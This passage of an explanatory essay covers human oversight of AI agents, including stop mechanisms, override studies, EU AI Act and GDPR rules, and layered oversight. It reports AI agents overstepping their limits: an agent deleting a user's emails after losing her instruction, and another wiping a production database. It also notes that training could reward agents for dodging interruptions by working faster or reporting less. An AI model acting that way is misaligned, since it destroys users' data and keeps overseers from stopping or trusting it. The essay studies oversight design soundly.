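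Software engineers often avoid this problem by grouping steps into a *transaction*, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Where that is impossible, an overseer needs to be able to stop the AI either immediately or at the next point where the task is safe to leave. Yue needed an immediate stop, because every further deletion did damage and no deletion depended on the next. For an agent that has moved nine tenths of a set of records, finishing the current batch may be safer.

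Once stopped, the agent should leave any clean-up to a person, as in the file-transfer scenario from Microsoft's draft code. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. Knight's technicians also made things worse when they tried to fix a fault by removing good code from working servers. The agent should record which steps it completed so that the person can plan the repair.

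### Overrides that make things worse

People also override correct decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23.

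The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. At identifying birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

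The rule for when an agent should ask its overseer also shows why it is hard to improve a good system by overriding it. If every error counts equally, overriding helps only when the person fixes more wrong decisions than they spoil right ones. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, a person who spoils 2 percent of its right decisions has to fix more than 18 percent of its errors to help. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the same person would have to fix more than 198 percent, which is impossible.

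*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment on detecting lies in which people who saw the predictions of a model with 90 percent accuracy were right only 76 percent of the time. They must have reversed at least about 15 percent of the model's correct judgements, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

This arithmetic counts every error equally, but an overseer of a coding agent should not. Refusing a harmless deletion may waste ten minutes, whereas allowing a harmful one may destroy the database. An overseer can therefore lower accuracy and still reduce harm. Intervening is riskier when the person replaces the AI's decision with their own, as in these experiments, than when they only stop an action and look into it.

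Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision in every case, whereas an overseer on the loop steps in far less often. AI has also improved greatly since then, so human involvement probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks.

The newer evidence is mixed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and picking the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right. Only 7.7 percent of the teams' final answers differed from both AI responses, so much of the people's contribution seems to have been choosing well between the two.

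In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people could correct the intermediate concepts a model used to reach its answer, but these corrections raised accuracy only for people working with an inaccurate model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong and people needed to correct it, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance.

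Several studies suggest ways to help people correct an AI more accurately. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check facts. When people saw the evidence an AI had gathered but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on items the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on items it had judged wrongly. An overseer could likewise read the list of affected files before the AI reviewer's opinion.

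*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined a method in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, mostly because people who have already made up their minds seldom change them when the AI is right. The second person judges only the disagreements, but the first must judge every case, so the method would suit a small class of high-stakes actions.

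People may also improve if they find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. It found tentative evidence of better results in studies where participants learned the outcomes of their decisions. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that feedback caused the gains. An organisation could still easily tell its overseers what happened after each override.

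### Corrections during a task

Agents often fail to correct a mistake after being told they are wrong. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems make decisions about hospital patients step by step as test results arrived. They took 150 cases in which a system had made its first serious error and continued each from the same point in different ways. In one version the system received only an instruction to reconsider, while in another it received a structured correction stating the problem, the right action and the clinical reason.

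| | Instruction to reconsider | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error fixed | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Recovered to a defensible course | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New potentially unsafe decision soon afterwards | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The detailed correction worked far better overall, but a new potentially unsafe decision followed it more often within the next two steps. This may be because a system that accepts a correction changes more of its plan, which leaves more room for new mistakes. An overseer who corrects an agent should therefore explain the reason and then watch the next few steps closely before turning to another agent.

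### How corrections become rules and training

A correction given only in conversation lasts until the agent loses that part of the conversation, as happened to Yue. Anything that must hold in later sessions should be set as a permission or another limit that software enforces outside the agent.

A lasting rule made in response to an error can be too narrow. In October 2011, Knight mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that one system and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had never considered whether its controls could stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them, and ten months later a different system sent millions of erroneous orders.

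A rule can also be too broad, like the Air Force's ban on unauthorised firing, or it can create a new hazard. Patriot's standby rule was a sensible response to the Tornado loss, but it gave "ready" a second meaning, which the officer who gave the "ready" order overlooked.

Before adopting a new rule, an organisation can test it against records of past actions to see whether it would have stopped the original incident and similar ones, and how much harmless work it would have blocked. Rehearsing the rule with the people who will use it could reveal misunderstandings like the one over "ready".

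Developers can also use overseers' corrections to train the model, but then the model learns from mistaken overrides too. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 99 percent right. An overseer fixes 60 of the 100 wrong ones and overturns 2 percent of the right ones, which is 198. Of the 258 corrections, 77 percent train the model against a correct decision. As the agent improves, this share rises unless the overseer also becomes more accurate.

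Having a second person check the corrections before training would remove many of the bad ones, and this is practical because there are far fewer corrections than decisions. The overseer should also record why they stepped in. A note such as "Stopped because the folder was shared" identifies the problem, whereas a refusal without a reason could mean that the command was dangerous, badly timed or merely unfamiliar.

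If developers score every interrupted task as a failure, training may reward an agent for avoiding interruptions, for example by working faster or reporting less. An agent that stops promptly when told to should score at least as well as one that finishes before anyone can object.

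## Who answers for the outcome, and what the law requires

When an AI system does harm under human supervision, the supervisor is responsible for failing to prevent it if they knew or should have known of the danger, had the power to stop it, and had time to use that power. Many supervisors have a duty to prevent harm without meeting all of these conditions. People often ask first why the supervisor did not stop the harm, which is unfair if the supervisor could not have done so.

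Summer Yue saw her agent deleting emails but could not stop it from her phone. The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could have held their fire, but had almost no way to know that the symbol on their screen was a British aircraft.

The words "should have known" apply to Uber's operator in Tempe, who shared responsibility with the company for Elaine Herzberg's death because an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The argument applies only to overseers who could not have prevented a harm, so it does not excuse someone who could have prevented it but was looking at a phone.

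Someone who has no time to intervene at the critical moment may have had time to prevent the harm earlier. A developer who gives an agent the password to a whole account at 6 p.m. and goes to bed cannot stop a deletion at 2 a.m., but could have given the agent more limited access. Philosophers use the term *tracing* for attributing responsibility for an outcome to an earlier choice whose risks the person could foresee. When an AI works unattended, most of the overseer's responsibility probably lies in such choices.

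An overseer who accepts a job has a duty to try to do it, but the employer is still responsible for whether the job is possible. If a lifeguard agrees to watch ten beaches at once and somebody drowns, the person who drew up the rota is more responsible than the lifeguard.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the human supervisor often gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents in automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of an Air France airliner, and the media coverage that followed. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. This can happen unintentionally or by design.

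Johann Laux gave a more recent example on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026. After two Boeing airliners crashed, people blamed the pilots before they understood that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

Misplaced blame is unfair, and it can also leave the cause of the harm unfixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent does €200,000 of damage a year. A delay on deletions would cost the company €10,000 a year and prevent 90 percent of the damage, while closer attention from the employee overseeing the agent would prevent 10 percent. If the company has to pay for the damage, it gains €170,000 a year by adding the delay. If it can avoid paying by blaming the employee for carelessness, it saves €10,000 a year by not adding the delay, and the employee can prevent at most €20,000 of the damage.

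Who pays for a harm, who has to explain it and who deserves blame are separate questions. Employers commonly pay for their employees' mistakes at work whether or not the employee did anything shameful, so a company can owe compensation and an explanation even if no individual in it deserves blame. Somebody has to answer for the harm, but that alone doesn't justify blaming the overseer, even though the overseer is a definite person.

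A second objection is that the threat of blame keeps overseers alert, and it may do so for those who would otherwise look at their phones. But Mackworth's observers did no better when he urged them to be especially attentive, and blaming overseers more heavily doesn't give them a stop button or more time to intervene.

### Do rules that require an overseer help?

Lawmakers worried about automated decisions have often required a person to supervise them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies assume that they can, a government agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human overseer as the safeguard, which Green says creates a false sense of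 security.

Laux said on the podcast that studies find people trust an AI system more if they hear a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whose list of nine roles DiNapoli borrowed, criticize a way of thinking they call the MABA-MABA trap, after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice something a machine does badly, add a person who does it well, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. But the combination has problems of its own, such as a person who stops checking because the machine is usually right. The professors argue that the law should regulate the whole system of person and machine, and specify which of the many possible roles the person is there to fill.

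There are good replies to parts of this criticism. Green's first claim is too broad if it means that people never improve on an algorithm, because people who are better than the AI at a task often do. Human involvement can also have purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI rules, treats fairness as partly a matter of accountability and empathy. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their case, even if that person decides no more accurately than the machine. An agency that keeps people involved for this reason should still say so and find another way to catch errors.

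Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve those justifications before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Green does not suggest dropping the overseers and keeping the algorithms, which would also be a mistake. The proposal seems sensible for a tool that decides who gets a benefit and stays in use for years. It would be hard to apply to coding agents, whose makers replace the underlying model every few months.

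### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct unfair advice from an AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-step experiment.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for jobs or loans. They added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they received a loan, tripled it, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

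1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each made twelve choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
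| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They did not follow either one closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But this limited influence was enough for the generic AI to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. The professionals' own preferences about applicants affected their choices as much with an AI as without one.

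The payment scheme probably discouraged people from correcting the AI. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following it, whichever version they had, so anyone who overrode the discriminatory AI on principle could expect to earn less. The experiment therefore imitates a workplace rather well, but it is a poor test of what people do when fairness costs them nothing. In interviews with 13 participants, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

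An overseer on the loop seems unlikely to correct more of the AI's decisions than the participants, who were in the loop. The version of the AI affected gender bias more than the presence of a person who could overrule it. However, removing gender and nationality from the banking model before use lowered its accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 percent.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers alone. It recommends clear rules for overriding an AI, continuous monitoring of results, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

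### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets oversight rules for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

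Article 14 deals mainly with the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The table compares these rules with the conditions for holding an overseer responsible.

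| Condition | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The deployer picks competent, trained people. |
| Power | Overseers can decide not to use the system, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The deployer gives them authority. |
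| Time | Nothing explicit |

The better reading is that a system fails the general requirement of *effective* oversight if nobody could press its stop button soon enough, though a provider could argue that the button satisfies the list. Article 26's "necessary support" is also best read to include enough hours to do the work. An express rule about time would have been clearer.

The Act's treatment of over-reliance also seems weak. A training slide can easily enable people to "remain aware" of a bias, but knowing about a bias does not remove it.

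The two articles place duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the overseer personally, which gives the overseer some protection against the moral crumple zone. That protection is incomplete. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how far a person followed the instructions for use will matter if the system causes harm. An employer could write careful instructions, give nobody time to follow them, and then blame the overseer.

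Article 26 also gives deployers duties that no individual overseer could carry out. Deployers must keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must report a serious incident to both immediately.

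### Two people for a face match

Most of Article 14 concerns people on the loop, but it requires people *in* the loop for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

Invented error rates can illustrate the benefit of a second verifier. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 50 are wrong, and each verifier mistakenly confirms 20 percent of the wrong matches and rejects 5 percent of the right ones. One verifier would let through 10 wrong matches and reject about 48 right ones. Requiring confirmation from two verifiers who judge independently would let through about 2 wrong matches but reject about 93 right ones. The second verifier is worthwhile if a wrong match leads to an arrest.

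This depends on the two verifiers working independently. If the second can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match, they may just agree, and the number of wrong matches will stay nearer to 10. The word "separately" in the Act suggests that the legislators had this in mind. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the two people may include the person operating the system. That person may already have formed a view.

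The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there. A wrong match in these areas can do the most harm to the person identified.

### When the rules start

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

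The delay happened because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are finished, so companies should not count on another extension.

High-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly could stay outside the oversight rules indefinitely. Few AI products stay the same for long, but the exemption gives providers a reason to call their changes minor.

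The Omnibus also softened the general duty to train staff about AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge, but now they only have to take measures to support it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their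 side, and contest the decision.

Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read the first part of Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. Under that reading, an overseer on the loop changes little. Suppose a bank's system decides 1,000 loan applications while an employee watches a dashboard and reverses 20 of the decisions. Nobody contributed to the other 980. But the right to human intervention, a safeguard that accompanies the exceptions to the basic prohibition, involves someone on the loop, who reconsiders a decision the machine has already made. The employee's role may therefore satisfy that safeguard without being enough to avoid the prohibition.

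A person who approves without reading probably does not satisfy Article 22 either. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

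In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal was separate from the Omnibus on AI.

### Weapons under an operator's supervision

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, addresses the timing of intervention, which Article 14 leaves out. Its 2023 version defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, whose operator is on the loop, as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon system fails.

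The clause about failure is valuable because it rules out a stop command that works only while the weapon is behaving properly. Yue's messages were similarly useless once her agent had lost her instruction. The definition still has a gap, because it covers only "unacceptable" damage. A system could destroy one friendly aircraft before its operator stopped it and still arguably fit.

The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It exempts some operator-supervised weapons, such as those that protect staffed bases and ships from sudden attacks, from the extra senior review that other autonomous weapons need. These weapons therefore get less review even though they are used when operators have the least time to act. The exemption is defensible because incoming missiles leave no time for a slower response,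 but it makes good design more important than the operator's vigilance.

### Can an AI reviewer do a person's legal duty?

An AI reviewer like those in Claude Code or Codex cannot be the overseer that the AI Act requires. Articles 14 and 26 both specify natural persons, as does the two-person rule, so a second AI model could not replace either verifier. An AI reviewer would not help with Article 22 of the GDPR either, because a decision that one machine makes and another approves is still solely automated.

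The reviewer can still help a company comply. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that technology may support, and the Act allows providers to build oversight measures into the system. An AI that examines thousands of actions and flags ten for a person could make that person's oversight more effective.

It is less clear whether a person may supervise only the AI reviewer and leave it to check the individual actions. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". If the reviewer turns down a job applicant by mistake, someone who finds the error the next day can reverse it, so supervising the reviewer might be enough. If the reviewer approves a payment that nobody can recover, the overseer could have stopped it only by knowing about it beforehand. On a plain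 reading, the Act leaves less room for an AI reviewer as outcomes become harder to undo.

Many uses of AI reviewers fall outside these rules. An agent that fixes bugs in a photo-editing program is not high-risk under the Act, however badly it behaves. But Article 14 would apply if a company built an agent to rank job applicants, even if that agent used the same model and the same reviewer.

Judging by Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a human on the loop probably won't catch much that an AI reviewer misses. But the person can take the system out of use, change its rules, and decide what to tell the people it harmed. An AI reviewer has no authority to do these things in either product.

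A person can also be questioned, sued or dismissed over an outcome, which makes little sense for a model. This accountability is sometimes the main reason for keeping a human involved. But a person who is there only to be answerable, with no real chance to affect the result, is in a moral crumple zone. Accountability is worth something to victims only if the person who answers can also change what happens next time.

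### Layers of oversight

A company can avoid relying on one person by dividing the work. After a seminar of specialists in law, psychology and computer science, Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation often needs at least three layers. The table gives their hospital examples and invented counterparts for a company with a coding agent.

| Layer | In a hospital | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
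| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an error in the AI's report on one patient | A developer stops a session that is deleting the wrong files |
| Systemic | A designer notices that the AI's performance is drifting over many cases and retrains it | A security team reviews a month of actions and removes a permission that agents keep misusing |
| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining | An officer outside engineering finds that agents' logs are incomplete and suspends their use |

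The layers work at different speeds, so an organisation should assign each danger to a layer that can act in time. Nobody in the real-time layer could have saved the PocketOS database, but the systemic layer could have, by restricting what the agent's credentials allowed. Discrimination in hiring may become obvious only across a year's worth of decisions, so it too belongs mostly to the systemic layer.

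Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it. Multiple layers of oversight can make this worse if the people in each layer assume that another is checking. An organisation should therefore write down which layer is supposed to stop each serious harm it can foresee, and who in that layer has the authority to do so. If an entry is blank, the nearest operator will probably take the blame for that harm.

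An organisational chart is not enough to document human oversight, but IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to one and assume that it will do. On the podcast, Laux imagined a company that gives its new overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box for having instructed them. The company would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked.

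*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. Checklists take few resources and are easy to repeat across many systems. They catch some failures, such as an overseer with no access to the stop button, but cannot show whether an overseer with access would press it. A reasonable compromise is to use checklists for every system and add tests with planted errors for the few that can do serious harm.

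In an earlier article, Laux suggested borrowing from democratic government, which has long assumed that officials will sometimes be incompetent or self-interested. It therefore checks them through elections, courts, and constitutional limits on their powers and terms. Laux calls the equivalent for AI *institutionalised distrust*. Overseers would have to give reasons for their decisions, serve limited terms, and sometimes decide in groups. This suits high-stakes public decisions better than routine software work, where a panel would be excessive for a problem like a deleted folder. But even a small company could rotate its overseers and have somebody else read a sample of their decisions.

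### Who should hold the stop button

The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed did not want to challenge their organisations' guidelines. An overseer whose bonus depends on shipping the product has an even stronger reason to keep quiet. The person with the final say on stopping a system should therefore sit outside the team that gains from its speed, and everyone should know who that is. An outsider knows less about the work, so the team should still watch its own agents day to day. The outsider needs the power to stop the agents, a direct line to the people who raise concerns, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

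Overseers also need to know what will happen to them if they stop the system and nothing was wrong. If an unnecessary stop costs the company €2,000 in lost time and a missed fault costs €1 million, the company should want a stop whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.2 percent.

The overseer's own stakes are different from the company's. Suppose the overseer loses 1 unit of standing with their manager for an unnecessary stop and 10 units for a missed fault, but only half of missed faults are traced back to them. If the chance of a fault is *q*, stopping is in the overseer's interest when *q* × 0.5 × 10 > (1 − *q*) × 1, or when *q* is above about 17 percent. An overseer who puts the chance of a fault at 10 percent will let the agent continue, and the company will lose €100,000 on average to save €2,000.

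The company could lower the overseer's threshold for stopping the system to 0.2 percent by making the blame for missed faults about a hundred times heavier. Cutting the penalty for unnecessary stops to a hundredth of its size would have the same effect, cost almost nothing, and avoid making the overseer absorb the blame for the system's failures.

If overseers face no penalty for stopping the system, some may stop it at the slightest doubt. This would be a problem in a hospital or a power grid, where stopping is itself dangerous. The organisation can deal with it by reviewing the pattern of stops over several months and improving the guidance or the alerts, without holding any single stop against the person who made it.
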